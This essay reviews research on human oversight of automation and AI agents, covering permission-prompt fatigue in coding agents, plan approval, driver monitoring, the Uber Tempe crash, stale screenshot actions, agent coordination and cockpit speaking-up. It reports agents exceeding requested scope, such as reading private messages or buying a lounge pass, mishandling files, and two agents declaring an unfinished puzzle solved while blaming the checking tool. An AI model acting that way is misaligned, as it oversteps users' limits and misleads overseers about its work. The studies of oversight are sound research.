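Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz introduced graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal, and the alert's colour or spoken wording indicated how likely a signal was. The alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded with all-or-nothing alerts in *Supporting Attention Allocation in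 Multitask Environments* (2014). With graded alerts, people reported more trust, followed the alarms more often, and did better on both the alert task and the other task. They did best when they could also check an alert against the raw data.

Both were laboratory studies. At work, people may learn that amber alerts are almost always false alarms and stop opening them. In the example, they would then miss 1.3 of the 4.5 harmful actions that the detector flags. That may be acceptable if those actions can be undone, but not if one of them wires money abroad.

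### Approving without reading

An agent that asks permission for every action is like a detector with its threshold set to zero. If five of 1,000 actions are harmful, it flags those five and the 995 harmless ones, so only 0.5% of its requests should be refused. The person has to review all 1,000 requests to find the harmful actions.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they review, since a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.5% of the prompts in the example. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything. But they can easily reject a plan for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the work done another way, so the two rates measure different kinds of judgement.

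The company's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was justifying its plan to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, and low figures for human review made that change look better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than a developer to protect the files. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The decline over a session could partly be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so account for more of the later responses. Even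 so, the commands were clearly dangerous, and it is hard to believe that most of these testers read the prompt and judged the command safe.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The actions included reading passwords and changing live systems, and their effects may never appear in the code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems.

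The answers are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that a manager can't learn much about how someone handles permission prompts from how carefully they review code. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without much scrutiny.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect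 fatigue or a deadline more than growing trust.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can stop approving individual actions and still monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

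Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether they catch more errors or fewer, because errors that nobody notices don't lead to interruptions. If experienced users' agents made errors in 12% of turns and the users interrupted three quarters of those turns, their interruption rate would be 9%. It would also be 9% if they missed every error and interrupted 9% of turns for other reasons.

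Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input however well the user monitors the agent. Measuring missed errors would require examining a sample of turns that nobody interrupted.

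### What a request should show

An approval request that shows only a command can be impossible to judge. For example, approving `python3 setup.py`, a command from the study of mishandled files, authorises whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that a raw command on a single line is still the most common form of request in products that people use.

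Even an exact description of an action may not give the user enough information to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

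They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
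| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence added about eight percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller prompts.

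These volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. If only 0.5% of requests were unsafe and the volunteers refused safe ones at the same rate as before, then in every 1,000 requests they would refuse about 141 safe ones to stop about four of the five unsafe ones. Real users would surely refuse fewer safe requests, but they would probably also approve more unsafe ones.

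### When to ask

A designer can have the person approve each action, approve a plan before work starts, approve only actions that can't be undone, or review the work afterwards. Suppose 20 tasks involve 1,000 actions, and eight of those can't be undone. Anthropic estimated the same share, 0.8%, by using its own model to classify actions by customers' agents.

| What the person reviews | Decisions | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
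|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1,000 | Any harmful action, before it happens | Actions the person approves without reading |
| Each plan | 20 | A misunderstood goal or unsuitable method | Departures from the plan, and errors in details |
| Irreversible actions only | 8 | Permanent damage, before it happens | Reversible errors that nobody notices later |
| Finished work | 20 | Errors visible in the result, and patterns across tasks | Harm that is already permanent, and silent defects |

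Approving each action would take more than nine hours at 33 seconds a decision. Even in a short session, people asked to approve each action allow many that they should block. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

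Approving a plan takes one decision per task and comes when corrections are easiest to make. But people often accept flawed plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants worked with an assistant on everyday jobs such as paying a credit-card bill or booking a repair. Between 73% and 97% of them, depending on the task and group, trusted the three flawed plans. Those who could edit the plans made the three correct ones slightly worse on average. The assistant used an old language model, but the errors that matter here are the ones people made in reviewing the plans. The experimenters also set the tasks, whereas Claude Code users know what they want, which may help explain why they reject so many plans.

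An agent can also depart from its plan during the work. About half the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested. A designer can add checkpoints, and the best spacing depends on how often steps fail and how long it takes to check and redo them. If each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step task has a 35% chance of being right throughout.

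Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. In their experiment, 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether people missed fewer errors.

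Asking only about irreversible actions would cut the 1,000 prompts to eight. If the early and late rates from Anthropic's experiment carried over, eight prompts would stop more harmful actions than 1,000 would, provided that at least 30% of the harmful actions were among the eight. But fewer prompts may not make people that much more attentive. In Yan's experiment, another group left the routine decisions to an automated reviewer, which referred ten actions to them, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no more often than the people who decided on everything, though those people saw only eighteen prompts, which may have been too few to tire them.

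The agent or its designer must also sort the actions correctly. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but opening confidential files cannot be undone, as the Medicare case shows, even though it changes nothing on the disk. When Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's ban should have covered.

Reviewing actions afterwards suits work that is easy to undo, such as edits to unreleased code. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear and examining a system's behaviour over days or weeks. The longer review can reveal a pattern that no single decision would, such as an agent regularly editing files outside its task. But someone has to keep and read the records, and only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey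 said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

For most coding work, it would be sensible for a person to approve the agent's plan, approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it, and review the rest before release. Many developers already want something similar. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Letting users choose which actions needed their approval worked badly in Yan's experiment. A third group set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every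 action.

Part of that gap exists because the strictest users had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. Even counting those automatic refusals, the group blocked only 97 of 245 such actions (40%), and its members felt about as much in control as everyone else. Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, and the experiment doesn't explain why the group approved so many actions.

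## How a machine observes the people it works with

When someone clicks "approve" on a command, a coding agent receives only the click. It proceeds the same way whether the person studied the command for a minute or clicked out of habit. Machines in general can record people's actions precisely, but they have to infer the attention or intention behind them.

| What the machine senses | What it usually infers | How the inference fails |
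|---|---|---|
| Force on a steering wheel | The driver is holding the wheel and supervising | A weight also produces force, and a light grip may not |
| Direction of the eyes and head | The driver is watching the road | The driver sees a hazard but expects the car to deal with it |
| An edit to shared work | The person wants the work to change | The person was trying something out or doing a separate job |
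| A message | The person will do what they wrote | The person changes their mind, or the machine doesn't use the message in its own plans |

### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Many cars can steer and control their speed on a motorway while the driver supervises. The driver may have to take over at any moment, so the car needs evidence that they are still paying attention. The older method measures torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car shows a reminder and then sounds an alarm.

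Steering torque is easy to measure, but it is a poor sign of attention. On a straight road, a driver resting one hand on the wheel applies very little, while a weight hung from the rim applies a lot. In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They received nearly 4,000 attention reminders, about half of them when they already had a hand on the wheel. They usually silenced a reminder within seconds by nudging the wheel, which worked whether or not they had looked up.

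The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates where the head is pointing and, if the pupils are visible, where the eyes are looking. The system can detect a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, and head direction is only a rough substitute because people can glance down without moving their heads.

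Even perfect eye tracking would measure only where the driver looks. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this.

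The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. In terms of the four steps, they noticed the object but didn't recognise in time that the car was failing to respond to it. A camera would have classed all 21 as attentive. The 28% may not carry over to public roads, because people may feel safer on a test track.

Gaze reveals inattention much more reliably than it confirms attention. A driver who has looked at their lap for five seconds is not watching the road, but one who is looking ahead may not be ready to brake. A response that depends on the traffic, such as moving a foot toward the brake when the car in front slows, would be stronger evidence of attention. However, a driver supervising good automation seldom needs to respond this way.

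### European rules and ratings in 2026

The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in every newly registered car since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A separate requirement covers drowsiness, which a car can estimate from steering alone. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, also requires cars that steer themselves under supervision to monitor the driver's engagement.

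Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, goes further in its 2026 tests by giving credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head, and for adjusting the car's other warnings to the driver's state. Manufacturers can sell a car without these points, but many want a high star rating.

The time limits are a compromise. At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds, which is a long way without the driver watching the road. A much shorter limit would produce more needless alerts when drivers check the dashboard, and people learn to ignore needless alerts. None of these measures would have helped the 21 drivers who were already looking at the object.

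### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and a test operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

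The article *Blind Spot* explains that the system reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it lost the history that would have shown her moving into the car's path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do that. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. The car began to slow gradually in the last moments and, according to *Blind Spot*, alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

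The operator had been looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and blamed Uber for doing too little to counter it.

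The car also failed to monitor the operator. It depended on her to brake but could not respond when she stopped watching. A camera inside the car was filming her, but the self-driving system did not use the footage. Volvo's function for detecting driver alertness was off, like its other safety functions. Uber's staff could review the recordings after a drive, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. A second person in the car might have noticed the operator looking down.

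A simple timer on the operator's gaze might not have helped much. If she had looked down at the moment the system detected the pedestrian, a timer set to the current European limit of 3.5 seconds at 45 mph would have warned her 2.1 seconds before impact. If she then took 1.5 seconds to react, she would have had 0.6 seconds to brake hard, which would have cut the car's speed by only about 9 mph. A distracted person may well take longer to react. With the same reaction time, an alert at the moment of detection would have left her 4.1 seconds to brake, and the car could have stopped in about three.

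An experimental car often meets objects it can't identify, so sounding an alert for every one would produce too many false alarms. The car could instead sound the alert only when the operator was looking away. If she watched the road 80% of the time, and the objects appeared regardless of where she was looking, this rule would remove about four-fifths of the alerts. The remaining fifth would come when she was least likely to have seen the object herself. Tracking both the objects and the operator's gaze seems better than relying on either alone, although it wouldn't help someone who looks at a hazard and expects the car to brake.

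Another approach reverses the roles. In a design that de Winter and others studied in a driving simulator, the person drives, and the computer takes control only if an eye tracker shows that they are distracted. The computer doesn't signal when the backup is active, to discourage the driver from relying on it. This keeps the driver involved, but it offers little to someone who bought the car so that it would steer on long journeys.

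### Agents that act on an old picture

Some AI agents operate a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Most of them work from screenshots. The agent's software takes a screenshot, and a model reasons about it and chooses an action. The software then carries out the action, waits a fixed time and takes another screenshot. If a colleague edits the page while the model is reasoning, the agent cannot detect the edit until the next screenshot.

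*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its action on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A person who sees a button move during that delay can stop, but the agent will click where the button used to be. If a relevant part of the screen changes at random moments, once a minute on average, about 10% of actions will follow a change that the agent hasn't taken into account. With a change every ten seconds on average, about 48% will.

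One of the paper's examples is a colour-matching game in which the agent had to click a cyan square:

1. The software took a screenshot in which the cyan square was at a certain position.
2. The model chose that position and took 5.8 seconds to produce the click.
3. Meanwhile the squares rotated, and an orange one moved to the same position.
4. The click was now stale: it had been right for the screenshot, but it would have hit the orange square.

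In this run a second program stopped the click. Su and colleagues built the program, NightWatch, around a small model that examines the screen continuously while the main model reasons. The small model estimates the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared or whether the target is still there. It never chooses what the agent should do. Ordinary code compares its estimates with thresholds and applies three rules:

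- Interrupt: if a dialog box, an error or a different page appears while the main model is reasoning, cancel the reasoning and start again from the current screen.
- Void: if the target has gone or something covers it just before the action, discard the action and take a new screenshot.
- Wake: after an action, take the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled, instead of waiting for a fixed time.

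In the game, the small model estimated a 97% probability that the target was gone. The code canceled the click, and the main model then used a new screenshot to choose the right square.

The researchers tested NightWatch on 49 web tasks from DynaCU-Bench, in which pages change while the agent works. With a large model as the agent, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks. Success rates varied by four or five points between runs of the same setup, so the gain could easily be chance. With a smaller model, the success rate stayed at 34.7%.

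The evidence that NightWatch prevents stale actions is stronger. On 100 OSWorld tasks with the large model, stale actions fell from 17.4% of steps to 8.3%, and the time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by a third. On the web tasks, the target had changed in 3.6% of actions, and switching off the void rule raised that share to 15.9%.

Detecting a change is easier than judging whether it matters. An alternative to NightWatch that compared pixels before each click scored 33.3% on the web tasks, lower than the agent with no check, because it couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that mattered. NightWatch doesn't make the main model faster, so if the screen changes again before the model finishes a new answer, that answer will also be out of date.

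### Edits to shared work

NightWatch can detect that a screen has changed, but when a colleague makes the change, a machine may also need to infer what the colleague wanted. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, with professional designers and an agent that built web pages in Figma, a shared design program. The designers could watch each step on the canvas and edit the page while the agent worked.

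Ten designers used the first version. Watching the agent gave them ideas to contribute, and most wanted to change something themselves to show it what they meant. But the agent compared the canvas before and after each step without separating its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes misread or undid their edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while it worked.

The researchers then built a second version called CLEO. Before starting a task, CLEO checks what the designer changed while it was inactive. During the task, one module separates the designer's actions from the agent's and summarizes each. Another module compares the designer's actions with the remaining plan and revises the plan only if those actions conflict with it or indicate a new direction.

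Suppose the agent CLEO is making three product cards with square corners, and the designer rounds the corners of the first. The edit conflicts with the plan for the other two, so CLEO should round those as well. If the designer instead copies the first card to an empty part of the canvas and experiments there, CLEO should carry on, because nothing conflicts with its plan. The case is harder if the designer rounds the first card because it alone is a special offer. The edit is the same, but rounding all three cards would now be wrong. A short message stating the revised plan would let the designer correct it before CLEO changes the other cards.

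Twelve designers worked with the agent CLEO for 255 turns. They worked directly on the design alongside it in 33.73% of turns, for example by finishing one of its pending jobs or copying part of its unfinished work. They gave it further instructions or a new task in 26.67% of turns and stopped it in 7.06%. They left it alone for at least part of the turn in 69.41%. These categories overlap because a designer could do several things in one turn.

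The turn counts show that designers will work alongside an agent when they expect it to respect their edits, but not how often CLEO interpreted an edit correctly. The second study also had no comparison group, and CLEO differed from the first version in other ways, such as accepting new spoken instructions during a task. Still, an agent seems to need at least to separate the person's edits from its own, because otherwise it can't distinguish whose work it is undoing.

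### Do models keep track of a partner?

A machine can learn what its partner knows or plans directly from the partner's messages. Researchers have tested whether language models use that information, often by pairing two models so that no person can make up for their mistakes.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of coding agents that had two features to add to the same program. Each agent worked in its own copy and could learn about the other's changes only through messages. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

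The researchers reviewed 50 failures and attributed 42% to an agent proceeding as if its partner's work did not exist, even though the partner had described it clearly. In one case, an agent learned that its partner was adding a set of filters and then wrote code that ignored them. The agent had received the information, so a better message channel would not have been enough. Pairs that started with a plan had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. Agents that plan well may also be better in other ways, but asking for a plan first takes little effort.

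Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people with each other and with GPT-5.2. One partner, the director, described 12 baskets that had no obvious names, and the other had to put them in the right order. Each pair repeated the task four times with the same baskets. Pairs of people improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy and needed fewer words, because they settled on short names such as "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points each round. GPT-5.2 kept introducing new descriptions and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

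The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies fast. In the main experiment, the scores of 18 pairs, each made up of two copies of GPT-5.2, fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds. In follow-up tests with reasoning switched on, such pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the final round, but the evidence is slim because the researchers ran each test at most twice. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign that the pairs were building common ground even with reasoning on. Still, the steep decline may reflect the fast setting more than the model's ability. Mixed pairs of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 did worse, scoring between 8% and 63% in the final round.

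Seeing the work can help when conversation isn't enough. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (February 2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner knew the target pattern and gave instructions, and the other placed the pieces. Pairs got the pattern exactly right more often when the instructing partner received a picture of the work so far. With or without the picture, they didn't improve significantly over four puzzles, although the same pieces recurred.

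A machine can also lose track of what it and its partner have already done. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, a much older model, on four kinds of puzzle. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of them. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared the puzzle finished and blamed the tool. Agents failed to use such feedback in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones.

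Adding instructions for both agents, such as never to resubmit a rejected answer, raised average success to 70.5%. Success rose by 7 to 13 points on each of the four puzzles, but none of those gains was statistically significant on its own. Newer models may need less prompting, and Hernandez and Wilson don't claim that the failure rates they report apply to those models.

These experiments used artificial tasks, and most of the models have successors, but the results suggest that a designer shouldn't assume a machine is using everything its partner has told it. It is safer to give the machine a current view of the shared work and have it state its account of what the partner has done before it builds on that, so the partner can see any mistakes.

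### The privacy objection

A machine that monitors people needs data about them that they may not want to give. A camera that detects distraction can also record a driver yawning, crying or talking to a passenger. An agent that follows a shared screen may capture a colleague's private messages. Employees cannot easily refuse to be monitored. An employer who installs a camera for safety may later use it to discipline people for taking breaks.

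Monitoring may also benefit employers less than they expect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers also reported slightly more stress. This is a good argument against counting keystrokes to make people work harder, but a weaker one against a camera that wakes a lorry driver, which is meant to prevent a crash.

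A warning doesn't require a recording, which is the best reply to the objection. A car can process the images on board, warn the driver and delete the data. The General Safety Regulation requires roughly this for distraction and drowsiness warnings. The system may not record continuously or keep more data than it needs, and third parties may not have access to the data. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so a system can still detect a tired pilot or driver.

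Investigators know where the operator in Uber's Tempe crash was looking because the camera recorded her. If the car had deleted each picture at once, they would have had much less evidence about why she didn't react. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite the recording every minute or so and keep it only if the car crashes. The driver would then give up privacy only for the short period before a crash, which investigators have a strong reason to examine. Uber kept the recordings but seldom reviewed them, so its operators lost privacy without gaining much protection.

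Similar limits can work for office software. A program like NightWatch needs the latest few frames to decide whether a click is stale. Its model is small enough to run on a computer the user's organisation controls, so the frames need not go to an outside company. CLEO needs a record of which edits the designer made, but only until the task is finished. If a firm keeps that record afterwards and uses it to rank its designers, they have a reason to stop experimenting on the shared canvas, and the agent loses the edits it was meant to learn from.

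People should also be able to see what a machine has inferred about them. A driver can dispute "you looked down for four seconds" more easily than an unexplained attentiveness score, and a designer who reads "you want all three cards rounded" can say if that is wrong. Stating inferences this way requires no extra data and shows the machine's mistakes to the people best placed to correct them.

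## Speaking up, overriding and taking over

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 began its take-off from Washington in heavy snow. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the instruments showed far more thrust than the engines were producing. According to the NTSB, the first officer told the captain four times during the take-off run that something wasn't right. The captain replied that the reading was normal, and the first officer conceded that perhaps it was. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

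Doubt, rank, lack of authority, fear of embarrassment and lack of time can each keep a monitor from correcting an error, and the first officer may have faced all five. He had noticed the sign and half recognised what it meant, but he couldn't be sure. The captain outranked him, and at many airlines only the captain may abandon a take-off. Stopping unnecessarily would have been embarrassing, and another aircraft was about to land on the same runway. He also had less than a minute to decide.

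### How often pilots correct each other

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how often this last step fails on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight. Someone caught or discussed 18% of them. The other pilot did so in 63% of those cases, the pilot who had made the deviation in 17%, and someone else, such as an air traffic controller, in the rest.

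| Type of deviation | Recorded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |

Crews caught 14 of 18 wrong entries on the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 failures to verify a setting. A wrong entry stays on the panel and soon turns the aircraft the wrong way. A failure to verify leaves no sign, and it has no effect on the flight if the setting is right.

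Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, and first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1%. The two ranks made about the same number of deviations themselves. Berman couldn't tell from his seat whether a silent pilot had missed a deviation or had decided not to mention it, so the figures fit two explanations equally well. If both ranks noticed 40% of deviations, captains spoke up about 70% of the times they noticed one and first officers about 30%. If both ranks spoke up 70% of the times they noticed one, first officers noticed only 17% of deviations. Berman and Dismukes lean toward the explanation that first officers speak up less in their shorter article, *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), and call first officers' difficulty in challenging captains a persistent, unsolved problem.

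Pilots often have good reason not to mention a deviation. The average flight lasted two hours, so a crew that mentioned every deviation would have spoken up about every eight minutes. Dismukes and Berman note that a first officer must consider whether constant correction will make the cockpit tense, and that a captain who corrects everything may discourage the first officer from talking openly. Some deviations are also hard to challenge in time. For example, the monitoring pilot must announce that the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude just before a chime sounds. The flying pilot can't know that the call was missed until the chime sounds, and by then the call is redundant.

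The 18% is less serious than it sounds, because 89% of deviations had no visible outcome in the 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences. They also estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. They cite higher rates, 36% in audits of airline flights and 63% in a simulator, from studies that probably recorded fewer trivial deviations. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded what he saw.

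Crews had less excuse on 11 approaches that were too fast, too high or otherwise unstable. Eight crews continued past the point where their airline required them to climb away and try again. All eight had the aircraft under control before landing, one of them only at 200 feet. The monitoring pilot didn't state the size of the problem on any of the 11 approaches, as in "we're twenty knots fast". The airlines didn't require this, and Dismukes and Berman suggest that they consider requiring it, partly because a junior pilot can state a number more easily than a criticism.

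### Closing the loop

In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. In the earlier example, two pilots both heard 3,000 feet instead of 13,000, so neither could catch the error by checking the other. If one of them read back "descending to 3,000", the controller could catch it, being the only one who knew the correct altitude.

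The chance that a message is misheard and not corrected is the chance of mishearing it multiplied by the chance that the sender misses the wrong read-back. If pilots mishear one message in 100 and controllers catch 80% of the wrong read-backs, two messages in 1,000 go uncorrected, compared with ten without read-backs. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) found 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%, when hospital laboratory staff telephoned urgent results and asked the recipient to repeat them.

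Closing the loop may also get work done sooner. El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) reviewed 387 spoken orders from teams treating injured children, and found that staff completed orders about 3.6 times as fast when they had closed the loop. Some of that gap probably exists because a nurse who is free to answer an order is also free to carry it out. Reviews have found that team training improves how hospital staff behave at work, but the courses usually teach closed-loop communication along with several other skills, so it is hard to say how much this one contributes.

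A read-back checks whether the message was received, not whether it was correct. It also fails if the receiver repeats the words but understands them differently. An AI agent that answers "I'll fix the rounding" has confirmed very little, whereas "I'll round the tax once, on the invoice total" is specific enough for the person to spot a misunderstanding and correct it.

### Graded challenges

First officers often hint at a problem, as the one on the Air Florida flight did, and a busy captain can easily dismiss a hint. Trainers therefore teach a ladder of challenges. A common version, called PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On an unstable approach the monitoring pilot might go through these steps:

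1. Probe: "What speed are you aiming for?"
2. Alert: "We're twenty knots fast."
3. Challenge: "We're unstable. Go around."
4. Emergency: "I have control."

Under the related two-challenge rule, a monitor should take over, or call in someone more senior, if a partner ignores two clear challenges. Both give a junior person permission in advance to escalate, so that escalating looks more like following procedure than insubordination. The monitor should start lower on the ladder only when there is time. If each exchange takes five seconds and the runway is ten seconds away, a polite question uses half the remaining time.

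The evidence that such training works is mixed. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put anaesthesia trainees through a simulated operation, taught them the two-challenge rule, and then gave them a second simulation, in which they challenged senior doctors more effectively. Practice alone could explain part of the improvement. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists and found that a workshop on speaking up made no detectable difference. Trainees may have more room to improve, or a short course may not be enough to change habits formed over years. A phrase learned in a classroom also seems unlikely to help much if the captain or surgeon resents hearing it.

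### Machines that correct people

Machines can advise a person, refuse an instruction, or act without waiting. A machine has no career to protect, so rank and embarrassment don't keep it silent, but it can still be wrong or ignored.

Advice is the mildest form of intervention. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people liked a personable AI system better but were more likely to obey one that sounded robotic. In the most realistic experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people complied more with an AI system's wrong advice when the system expressed too much confidence, and less when its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

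Refusal stops an action but leaves the person in charge of what happens next. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015) programmed a small robot to check orders against conditions such as whether it could carry out the order, whether the speaker had the authority to give it, and whether the action was safe. When told to walk forward at the edge of a table, the robot declined and gave the reason. It walked after the person promised to catch it. The refusal worked like a challenge on the ladder because the robot stated its reason, which let the person supply the missing fact. A bare "permission denied" gives the person nothing to answer and encourages them to look for a way around it.

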